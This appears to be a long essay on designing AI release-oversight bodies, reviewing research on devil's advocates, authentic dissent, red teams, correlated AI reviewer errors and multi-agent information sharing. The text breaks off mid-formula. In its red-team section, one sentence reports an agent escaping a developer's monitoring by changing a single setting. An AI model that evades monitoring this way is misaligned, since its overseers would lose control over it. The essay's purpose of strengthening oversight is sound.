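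In other ways, an oversight body has a harder task. Any student can understand that a candidate is helpful to colleagues, but a fraud investigator may not understand why it matters that a model can recognise when it is being tested. She might therefore give the researcher's warning too little weight, or defer to him completely. The experiments provide little evidence about either response, because their unshared facts are easy to understand.

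The students' tasks also have a right answer, which the researchers chose in advance. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart varied whether groups believed their clues were sufficient to solve a murder. Across five studies of this kind, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when a task had an answer that members could show was correct (a correlation of 0.45), and they suggest presenting tasks that way. Nobody can honestly tell an oversight body that its file contains the answer to whether a model is safe, but the chair can break that question into smaller ones that people can check, such as whether anyone outside the company can still download the weights.

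An AI oversight body may never find out whether it was right. Hastie notes that intelligence analysts often learn the outcome late or never, partly because governments act on their warnings and so change what happens. Similarly, if the body delays a release because of a flaw and the company fixes it, nobody will know whether the flaw would have hurt anyone. Members therefore can't easily learn from experience whose warnings deserve more attention.

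The problem is probably easier in one respect than the experiments suggest. A hidden profile requires a group to combine many small facts, none of them decisive, whereas a single serious danger can be enough to stop a release. If the body's rules require it to investigate any specific warning before it decides, the security engineer only has to mention the contractor's account, not show that it outweighs the customer trial and the standard tests. Somebody can then check that afternoon whether the account still works.

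## Appointing people who disagree or assigning someone to object

A rule that an oversight body must investigate every specific warning has no effect if everyone agrees and nobody raises a warning. To make sure someone objects, whoever appoints the members can pick people who already disagree, or the chair can ask a member to argue the other side.

Psychologists call dissent *authentic* when the person objecting believes what she says. A *devil's advocate* is assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever she believes. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited a real opponent, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. The psychologist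 Charlan Nemeth, who tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), suspects that the Church examined the evidence more carefully because of him.

An assigned objector is much easier to arrange than a real dissenter. Any chair can appoint one immediately without replacing anybody, and colleagues have less reason to resent her, since the opinions may not be her own. A body that wants a real dissenter has to find her, appoint her and tolerate her disagreement. The practical question is how much a body loses by assigning an objector instead.

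### Disagreement on a hiring committee

The best evidence for real disagreement comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). Students in Munich played a committee hiring a long-haul airline pilot. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad.

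This was a hidden profile, so no student could tell from her own papers which candidate was best. Each read only six facts about each candidate, and those facts made the best candidate look slightly worse than the other three. In a pilot test, 87% of students who read everything picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who read a partial file.

The students memorised their facts, handed in the papers and privately wrote down which candidate they preferred. The experimenters then used those preferences to put the students into groups of three, so that they could vary how much a group disagreed while every group had the same facts. Because there were four candidates, all three members could prefer different ones and still all be wrong.

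| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had read all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Wider disagreement did not make groups more accurate. Groups that split two against one were right 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members preferred different candidates were right 43% of the time.

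The 26% is the most surprising figure, because nobody in those groups had initially wanted the candidate they chose. It is also the least certain, because the difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044) and would not have been if one fewer of the disagreeing groups had succeeded (*p* ≈ 0.07). The evidence for the increase to 62% is much stronger.

#### What the disagreement changed

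Schulz-Hardt's team videotaped the discussions and counted which facts came up. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One of the agreeing groups compared preferences, saw that they matched and stopped without mentioning a single fact.

The disagreeing groups talked more about every candidate, including the best one, even when no member had preferred that candidate at the start. Groups that agreed mentioned 46% of the facts about the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed but all preferred a worse candidate mentioned 58%, and groups in which one member supported the best candidate mentioned 77%. Once the researchers allowed for how much a group had discussed the best candidate, initial disagreement no longer predicted success.

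The disagreeing groups were also less inclined to keep repeating facts that everyone knew or that suited the speaker. This seems to matter less than the amount of discussion, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think groups need both, since in several other hidden-profile experiments more discussion alone did not improve decisions.

An objection can therefore be useful even if it is wrong. Suppose a member of an AI oversight body opposes a release because she thinks the model could help hackers. The others are sure she is mistaken and open the test report to prove it. While reading it, the virologist notices that the biology tests did not cover practical laboratory advice. If everyone had favoured release from the start, they might not have opened the report.

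#### How far the result carries

The experimenters did not assign people to groups entirely at random. They built groups whose members agreed whenever they could, and only students who had picked the best candidate after reading misleading papers could serve as that candidate's supporters. Those students may have been unusually careful readers, which could explain some of the rise from 26% to 62%. This problem affects the comparison between 7% and 26% less, because everyone in those groups had started with a wrong choice.

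The groups also knew more about their task than an AI oversight body would. The experimenters told them that members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best. The groups had to decide unanimously, so two members could not outvote the third.

### An earlier experiment that found no benefit

Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect twenty years earlier, in their student caucus experiment, but did not find it. In some of their hidden-profile groups, all four members read papers that favoured candidate B. In others, two members' papers favoured B and the other two members' papers favoured C, which should have led to disagreement. Of the 17 groups with conflicting papers that reached a decision, two (12%) chose the best candidate, A, compared with five (24%) of the 21 groups without conflicting papers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

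The most likely explanation is that the intended disagreement mostly did not occur. Stasser and Titus controlled what students read, but students did not always draw the conclusion that their reading supported. In the groups meant to split evenly between B and C, 46% of students preferred B, 33% preferred C and 21% preferred A. Brodbeck and colleagues later calculated that at most 15 of the experiment's 57 groups had started with the intended pattern of preferences. Schulz-Hardt's team avoided the problem by asking people for their preferences before assigning them to groups. They add that a group split into two pairs may argue differently from one with a majority and a lone dissenter, which nobody had tested.

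The older experiment gives more reason to worry about lone dissenters. Across all its conditions, 25 groups began with three members on one side and one on the other, and the lone member never prevailed. The majority's candidate won in 24 of these groups, and the other group chose someone nobody had supported. Some of the lone members were wrong, so they should not have prevailed.

In the pilot experiment, by contrast, 20 groups had two members who preferred the same wrong candidate and one who preferred the right one, and 13 of those groups chose the right candidate. This is the most encouraging result so far on the pass-through probability of a lone member. But the lone member had to persuade two people, who knew that a right answer existed. On a five-person oversight body, a lone member has to persuade at least two of four colleagues just to reach a majority.

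### Evidence for assigning an objector

Researchers have studied assigned objection for longer, mostly with business decisions. They have tested devil's advocacy, in which someone attacks a plan, and *dialectical inquiry*, in which someone also presents a rival plan. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise the earlier research as showing that both techniques worked better than relying on expert advice without any conflict. Relying on such advice is quite similar to the situation of an oversight body that receives a developer's release file and hears from no critic.

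Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers making strategic decisions in groups. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy, both forms of structured debate, made better decisions than groups that aimed for consensus, but their members were less willing to accept the decisions.

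Assigned objection can also help a group find facts that only one member holds. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) used Stasser's murder mystery, a "hidden profile" task in which members need to combine their clues to identify the culprit. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but they also had more personal friction ("affective conflict"). The researchers warn that the gain may be smaller where the hidden profile is stronger.

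It isn't clear what the advocates did to help. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, says the team asked them to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently, but did not observe them doing it. They may have got clues from quiet members, or only stopped the group from finishing early. Roberto adds that in his other research, advocates helped more when they got people to explore new options than when they criticized the existing ones.

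The thesis *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context* found a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. In its experiment, 148 people worked in groups of four on an exercise about surviving at sea. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate gave more accurate answers, but their members felt less cohesive, though they trusted one another no less.

### The same words from someone who means them

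Nemeth had doubted devil's advocates for years before she tested them. In her first experiment, each participant sat at a table with three others, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation in a personal injury case. Everyone wanted to award less than $150,000. The participants didn't know that the computer was supplying all the messages from their companions.

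For some participants, all the companions appeared to agree with them. For others, one companion argued for a much larger award. Some of these participants learned that this was the companion's real opinion, and others learned that the experimenter had asked the companion to argue for it, but both groups heard the same arguments in the same words.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a believer produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

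One might reply that people brushed the devil's advocate aside because they didn't know whether she meant it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested that directly with a management problem, which groups discussed for eight rounds. The objector again typed from one fixed script, in four versions of the situation:

- She believed the position, and nobody had asked her to argue it.
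- She was a devil's advocate, and the others didn't know her real view.
- She was a devil's advocate, and the others knew that she disagreed with what she was saying.
- She was a devil's advocate, and the others knew that she believed every word.

Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could. They produced more and better solutions only when the dissenter believed the dissenting view and had not been asked to argue for it. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate had this effect, whatever participants knew about the advocate's beliefs, so assigning the role to a sincere dissenter removed the benefit.

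#### What these experiments measured

Evidence about people's thoughts and solutions doesn't show whether they would make better decisions. The injury case had no right answer, so nobody can tell whether balanced thinking would have led to a better award. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions need not be better, and that reading a dissenting opinion alone may differ from arguing about it in a group.

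The scripts made the comparison fair, but they also took away most of what a devil's advocate could do, because scripted companions have no clues to reveal, however good the question. In the murder mystery, each member held information the others needed. An advocate who makes people defend their view may not change their minds, but may still bring out a fact that changes someone else's. That could be why assigned objection looked poor in Nemeth's experiments and useful in Waddell's.

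### Testing real and assigned dissent together

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with an assigned devil's advocate in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members agreed beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from seeking out information that supported the option they already favoured. Confidence helped explain the result, because a group that feels sure of its choice has little reason to look for evidence against it.

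Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used the same design to study a different failure, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even invest more in it. Groups divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

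An AI company may face this problem when it has spent months and a lot of money on a model that keeps doing slightly worse than expected on safety tests. Each small exception seems reasonable after the last one. The experiment suggests that having a sceptic on the oversight body might not be enough here, and that the chair should also require someone to argue for stopping.

In *The Value of Task Conflict to Group Decisions*, Boyle, Hanlon and Russo (2012) gave members of four-person groups a preference for one of two investments, then presented them with new information. Groups with conflicting preferences judged the information with less bias than individuals did, while groups without the conflict judged it with more. Members showed no measurable bias until their group reached agreement, after which bias appeared and kept growing.

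That gives a chair a good reason to delay agreement until all the evidence is in, including any outside evaluator's report.

### How the findings fit together

The experiments seem to contradict one another mainly because they compared different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Real disagreement and prior agreement | Choosing the best candidate | Real disagreement |
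| Waddell and colleagues | Devil's advocate and free discussion | Quality of the group's decision | Devil's advocate |
| Schweiger and colleagues | Structured debate and seeking consensus | Quality of the group's decision | Structured debate |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Real dissenter and devil's advocate with the same script | Solutions that individuals listed | Real dissenter |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement and devil's advocate | One-sided search for information | Real disagreement |

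The studies that favour devil's advocates compared them with having no organised objection, while the studies that count against them compared them with people who really disagreed. Both sets of results can be right. An assigned objector is probably better than none but less useful than someone who really disagrees.

The second half of that conclusion is less well supported. None of these experiments compared live groups that had a real dissenter with live groups that had a devil's advocate, using a problem with a known answer, to see which groups got it right more often. It also matters how much a real dissenter helps in an ordinary workplace, where people can't leave after an hour. Four decades of research have produced inconsistent findings on whether disagreement about strategy among senior managers helps their companies.

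### Choices for an AI oversight body

Choosing members for complementary knowledge does not guarantee that they will disagree. In the earlier example of a release decision, the alignment researcher, the security engineer and the virologist knew different things, but all three already favoured release when they arrived. A body that wants objections has to plan for them separately.

#### A seat for someone with doubts

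Schulz-Hardt's team could form each group after learning what people thought of the candidates. An oversight body can't select members by their views on each decision, because they serve for years and nobody knows what the next release file will contain. Schulz-Hardt's team acknowledges that the method works better for committees that meet for a single decision than for standing ones.

Asking applicants which of several past releases they would have approved, and on what conditions, could help an appointing committee find people who disagree. The committee would want at least one member who would have held back some releases that the others would have approved, but it should avoid anyone who would have held back every release.

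Suppose that 10 of every 100 releases have a serious flaw. One sceptic objects to eight of the flawed releases and 18 of the 90 sound ones. When she objects, the chance of a serious flaw is 8 in 26, or 31%, about three times the 10% base rate. Another sceptic objects to every release, so when he objects, the chance of a serious flaw is still 10%. His reasons might be worth hearing, but his colleagues learn nothing from the fact that he objects, and they will soon stop listening to him.

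A questionnaire could help to identify people who are willing to disagree. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) describes one with 26 items, tested on 1,481 people across four studies. But members need more than a willingness to object, and someone who objects to everything would also score highly. Candidates' answers about past releases are more informative than their scores.

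The company should also not call it the sceptic's seat, and the member who holds it should have the same title and duties as the others. In Nemeth's second experiment, a dissenter who sincerely held her position no longer had an effect when the others knew that she had been given the role. If a charter reserves a place for "a critical voice", colleagues may treat every objection from that member as part of the job.

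One such member may be too few. On a body of five, a second doubter makes the first less likely to keep quiet and makes it more likely that one of them is right. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend a wide spread of opinion in real organisations for much the same reasons. The pilot experiment found no benefit from wider disagreement, but its groups had only three people. The two doubters would ideally have different concerns, because two people who both distrust the company's cybersecurity are likely to overlook the same flaw in its biology tests.

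#### A rotating objector

A body whose membership is already fixed can assign a different member to object to each release, so that no one becomes known as the person who always objects. Academics do something similar when they appoint a "discussant" to criticise a paper. An essay in Time argues that where criticism is routine, nobody needs to be ashamed of receiving it or afraid to offer it.

An assigned objector should have more than ten minutes at the end of a meeting. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz's interview with Nemeth, describes a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After the firm has researched and chosen a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a real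 dissenter. She gives no figures on whether the practice has improved the firm's investments.

For a release decision, the objector might have three days to write the strongest honest case for delay, using the test results and whatever she can learn from staff. The memo is useful partly because writing it may change her mind, so she should end by dropping the role and telling her colleagues what she now thinks. They can't treat an assigned objection by itself as a sign of danger, because they hear one at every meeting, whether or not the model is safe. If she says she has come to believe the case she was asked to argue, they have some evidence for delay.

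Practitioners sometimes advise larger groups to appoint more than one objector. INTHEBLACK, an accountancy magazine, reports a recommendation of at least two for groups of seven or more. This is only a rule of thumb, but it is consistent with the poor record of members who stood alone against three others.

#### A separate red team

A body can also give the job of objecting to an outside *red team*, a group whose task is to defeat a plan or break a system. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie have recommended red teams as a stronger form of devil's advocacy, but Nemeth objects that the people on them are still playing an assigned role.

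Her criticism applies much less to a team that runs tests than to one that only argues, because other people can check a test result whether or not the person who found it is sincere. When the METR employee showed that an agent could escape Anthropic's monitoring by changing one setting, it didn't matter whether he personally thought the model was dangerous, since anyone who doubted him could change the setting and look.

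A red team also suits a body that lacks the skills or the time to attack a system itself. But the red team needs access to the company, which companies limit, and its members will not be at the meeting where the body decides. Someone at that meeting has to understand the red team's report well enough to answer a colleague who calls the attack unrealistic. Otherwise the company's representative will be the only person there who can explain it.

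I would not want a body with a vacancy to rely on the rotating objector alone. The evidence for appointing people who really disagree is stronger, and the escalation experiment suggests that an assigned objector is more useful alongside a real one. For a body with no vacancies, the memo is worth trying at once, since it takes only a few days of one member's time per release.

### What dissent costs

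Disagreement takes time. In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed talked for 70% longer than those that agreed, a difference of eleven minutes, and five groups were still talking after 45 minutes, when the experimenter asked for a decision. Eleven extra minutes matter little compared with the risk of a bad release, but a body that reviews dozens of minor updates can't argue over all of them and may have to save its objectors for the larger decisions.

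People also tend to dislike those who disagree with them. Waddell's groups found better answers but got on worse. Waddell and colleagues worry that such friction makes a decision harder to carry out, and recommend devil's advocates only for teams already used to constructive criticism. An oversight body has less reason to worry about carrying out decisions, since the company does that, but more reason to worry about bad feeling building up over the years. The thesis on the survival exercise concludes that assigned advocates may suit single meetings better than continuing relationships.

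How someone objects may reduce this drawback. MacBride (2015) describes research by Lindred Greer of Stanford and colleagues on 120 teams of business students in India and 41 teams at a Dutch financial company. Teams did best when one member, or a small minority, saw a disagreement and raised it so tactfully that the others didn't notice any conflict. These teams outperformed those in which everyone agreed and those in which everyone was at odds. The study relied on members' own reports of conflict, so some teams may have reported little conflict because things were going well.

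Tact can cause a safety body to overlook a warning. The parent who asked "Doesn't that field get wet?" was tactful, and an hour later nobody remembered that she had spoken. A member can be gentle about her colleagues' judgement and still state the fact bluntly, for example by saying that an outsider can download the weights and naming the account that makes this possible.

Real disagreement can also end in stalemate. One of the 18 groups with conflicting papers in the student caucus never reached a decision, even though the students had nothing at stake. Members of an AI body may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which sharing information will not settle. It helps if they separate that disagreement from disputes about facts, which they can send someone to investigate.

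The drawback that is easiest to miss is that the dissenter may be a token. A company can appoint one mild critic, let her speak at every meeting and cite her presence as proof that it welcomes criticism. She may not realise that she is being used this way. An outsider could get some idea of whether she is by following her objections through a year of releases and checking how often they led the body to ask for new evidence or add a safeguard. She was there for show if they never did and some of the problems she raised later appeared in the released models.

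## Using AI systems as reviewers

An oversight body that can't spare anyone for three days to prepare the case against a release could ask an AI model to write it in a few minutes. A model could also read every test transcript in a release file, which five part-time members are unlikely to manage. Both uses take little staff time, so the body may be tempted to add several AI reviewers at once.

A model should have to pass the same test as a human applicant, which is whether it would detect risks that the present members miss. The members also have to take its warnings seriously, and they may find a machine easy to ignore.

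### Whether a second model adds anything

The natural protection against one model's blind spots is to ask several models from different companies. This works only if they make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether models make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, where every question had three wrong options, the pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

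Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

This is a problem for anyone who treats agreement between models as confirmation. Suppose two models are both right on 75 of 100 questions and both wrong on 10. If each picked its wrong answers at random from three wrong options, they would agree on about 3 of those 10. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, they agree on 6, so a chair who trusts every answer they share accepts about twice as many errors.

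Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that. The simple version, which they refined, is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

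For example, suppose two models each get 90 out of 100 questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81 questions and both wrong on 1, so their results would match on 82. If they instead fail together on 7 questions, they are both right on 87, and their results match on 94. The similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical results. The refined version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

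Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. They worry that people will rely more on AI reviewers as models' mistakes get harder to spot, which is also when the reviewers may be most likely to share those mistakes.

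Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the answers of other models without an answer key. The graders favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after they adjusted for the models' accuracy. One grader from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). An oversight body should therefore avoid relying on a developer's own models to review that developer's release file, though using another company's model only partly helps.

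Both studies used models released by early 2025, and AI companies have since released far more capable ones. The studies also used exam questions, which are quite different from release files. Still, they suggest that five models from five companies count as fewer than five independent reviewers, and that the gap may have grown.

An oversight body can measure the discount for its own purposes. It can give a model a test with a thousand planted problems and repeat it the next day, while a busy professor might refuse a test with a hundred. The table of who catches what is fairly easy to fill in for models but hard for people. The test cases have to be new, because a model may have seen published ones during training.

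### Doctors and models on the same cases

Models can resemble one another and still differ from people. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five models on 2,133 written cases. They merged the ranked lists much as in the earlier study of pooled diagnoses, but also gave more weight to sources that had done well on other cases.

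The groups that mixed physicians and models were the most accurate. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician's list improved their result. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in about 30% of those. Together, the model and a physician therefore listed it in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone.

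That gain is smaller than it would be if the physicians' errors were unrelated to the model's. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they would then have caught about half of what the model missed, and the pair would have covered 83%. Some cases are probably hard for both physicians and models.

Five physicians together caught 55% to 65% of what a given model missed, while the models caught only 17% to 32% of what the five physicians missed. But these were old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and stronger ones may well have narrowed or reversed the gap.

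#### When people have to use the advice

In Zöller's study, a formula combined the physicians' answers with the models', so the physicians never saw what the models had said. A member of an oversight body has to read a model's warning and decide whether to believe it, and most of the benefit of combining the two can be lost at that step.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so it could have helped the physicians with access more than it did.

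An oversight body might do better to have its members and the AI model review the file separately at first. The model would list its concerns, and a staff member would add them to the members' combined list before the meeting. If the body has to investigate every specific warning, members will have to consider the model's specific warnings too, including those they would otherwise have skimmed past.

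### AI agents that fail to share what they know

When a release file is long, an oversight body may divide it among AI agents, so that one reads the biology tests, another reads the security logs, and they then confer. This creates a hidden profile, in which each agent holds facts that the others lack.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four village leaders have to choose between evacuating over a bridge, through a tunnel or by a road up the hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but no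 leader can work this out alone.

The table shows how often individual agents or people chose the right answer.

| Who took part | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, all 65 tasks | 8% to 22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best at pooling facts | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People in groups of four, the same three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

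On the three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 attempted, GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others. The human comparison included only 24 groups and didn't cover the other 62 tasks. GPT-4.1 also wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it could solve with all the facts and usually failed when it had only some of them, so the benchmark partly reflects how that one model performs.

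To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues made each one state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and that of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a smaller Google model, from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could reason well from the facts once an agent had shared them. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups had different tasks.

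Telling an AI agent to dissent had unpredictable effects. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to take an opposing stance, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23% to 49%. The same instruction cut the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 89% to 31%. Gemini scored 55% across the whole benchmark but 17% on the 18 tasks above, so results from a few tasks may be unreliable.

A short routine worked much better. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the favoured option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 80%, and two Gemini models made similar gains.

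Forced disclosure is harder in a real review. An agent in HiddenBench holds a few short facts and can state them all in one message, but an agent that has read 4,000 test transcripts has to choose which ones to mention. It may leave out an important transcript that looks harmless without the facts another agent holds.

### A program that chooses who speaks

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, published in August, used the same benchmark but replaced the fixed speaking order with a controller, a program that runs the discussion without answering the question itself. It repeats four steps:

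1. Each agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The controller estimates how uncertain the group is, how far the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence.
3. It chooses a request: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, offer a new fact, or hear evidence from an agent who has said little.
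4. It sends challenges and requests for explanation to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for evidence to the agent who has spoken least.

Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 26% with fixed turns and 83% with the best controller, which simply followed written rules. Agents given all the facts but no discussion averaged 70%. The newest model in the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2026, went from 43% with fixed turns to 100% with that controller, so newer models still failed to share facts, but good chairing fixed this. On a second set of tasks, about planning group trips, the rules produced a smaller gain, from 50% to 65%.

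The full system also tries every possible request and compares the results before choosing one. No human chair can do this, but the step doesn't matter much. In a version without it, tested on 15 models, the written rules scored 84%, compared with 29% for fixed turns.

Babu and colleagues then removed the requests one at a time. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points without the request to quiet agents, 3.8 without the request for new facts, and only 1.2 without the challenge. These differences are small (4.6 points is about three tasks out of 65), but they fit the human experiments, in which getting people to share facts the others lacked improved decisions more than arguing against the favoured option did.

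*Consilience* offers little support for mixing models. The best mixed group of four solved 97% of its tasks, while four copies of one strong model, Qwen3-32B, solved 98%. However, the agents differed mainly in the facts the researchers gave them. Release reviewers have to find the facts first, and a mixture of models could still help with that.

### AI objections in human meetings

AI can also help people disagree with one another. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leads to better decisions. They put 414 people into online groups of three to choose among three candidates for a faculty job. The task was a hidden profile in which each person's facts pointed to a different candidate.

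In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 monitored the chat. After new messages, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate when agreement seemed to come too fast. It carried out the highest-scoring intervention if the score was above 70. It wrote to everybody together in some groups and to each member privately in others. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not give away the answer.

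| | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | Private facts about that candidate that came out, of six |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| AI writes to each member privately | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| AI writes to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

The improvement is large and probably not due to chance (*p* = 0.009 with the two AI versions combined). But a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, so it failed if two members chose the best candidate and the third disagreed. Groups with the AI were far more likely to reach a unanimous vote of any kind. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading the last member, which an oversight body should not want if that member has a real concern.

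The experiment also can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from that of the summaries and nudges, because every group with the AI could receive all three. Córdova and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, an AI facilitator increased information sharing without reliably improving decisions.

#### Passing on a junior member's view

A member who is afraid to object might prefer to have an AI system object for her. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each group of four had three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors towards a cautious option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

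Every group made one decision without AI and another with one of two AI systems. The first system posted its own counterargument after every eight messages. The second also let the junior member send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior member knew about this, so the seniors could not tell that a person was behind any of the objections.

| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's views |
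|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The system designed to protect juniors made them feel less safe. They could watch the seniors dismiss their arguments on the screen. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors who used the relay typed somewhat more, but they also had to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, then wait for its next turn before their point appeared.

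The AI's own counterarguments were better for the juniors, who no longer felt like the only ones who disagreed. Neither system seems to have changed the decisions much, and about 80% of them matched what the seniors wanted. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, calls the effect on outcomes subtle. The tasks had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the seniors should have listened. Only 12 juniors tried each system.

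The relay hid who disagreed and also that anyone in the group disagreed at all. An oversight body could hide only the name, by having the chair read out a concern and say that it comes from a member who prefers not to be identified. The others would then know that a colleague believes it. Lee and colleagues did not test that version. On a body of five, the others may guess who wrote the concern, especially if it is about viruses and only one member is a virologist.

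An AI reviewer can't vote, resign or bring a point up again in informal conversation, so its pass-through probability depends on whether a person takes up its warnings. The body could give one member that job for each release, perhaps the rotating objector. She would read the model's list, throw out the warnings that make no sense and check the rest against the file. If the model has flagged a test that the company ran with web search switched off, she can bring the page that shows this to the meeting, and the other members can see that the setting was wrong without having to trust the model.

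## Voting, recording disagreement and deciding when to stop

Suppose the member does bring that page to the meeting. Two colleagues agree that the wrong setting makes the test worthless, and the other four think it hardly matters. Whether the release goes ahead now depends on how many objections the charter requires before the body acts. If that number is too high, the care taken in choosing the members can be wasted.

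### How many objections it should take

Take a body of *n* members who each object with probability *p*, independently of one another. The chance that at least *k* of them object is:

P(at least *k* object) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

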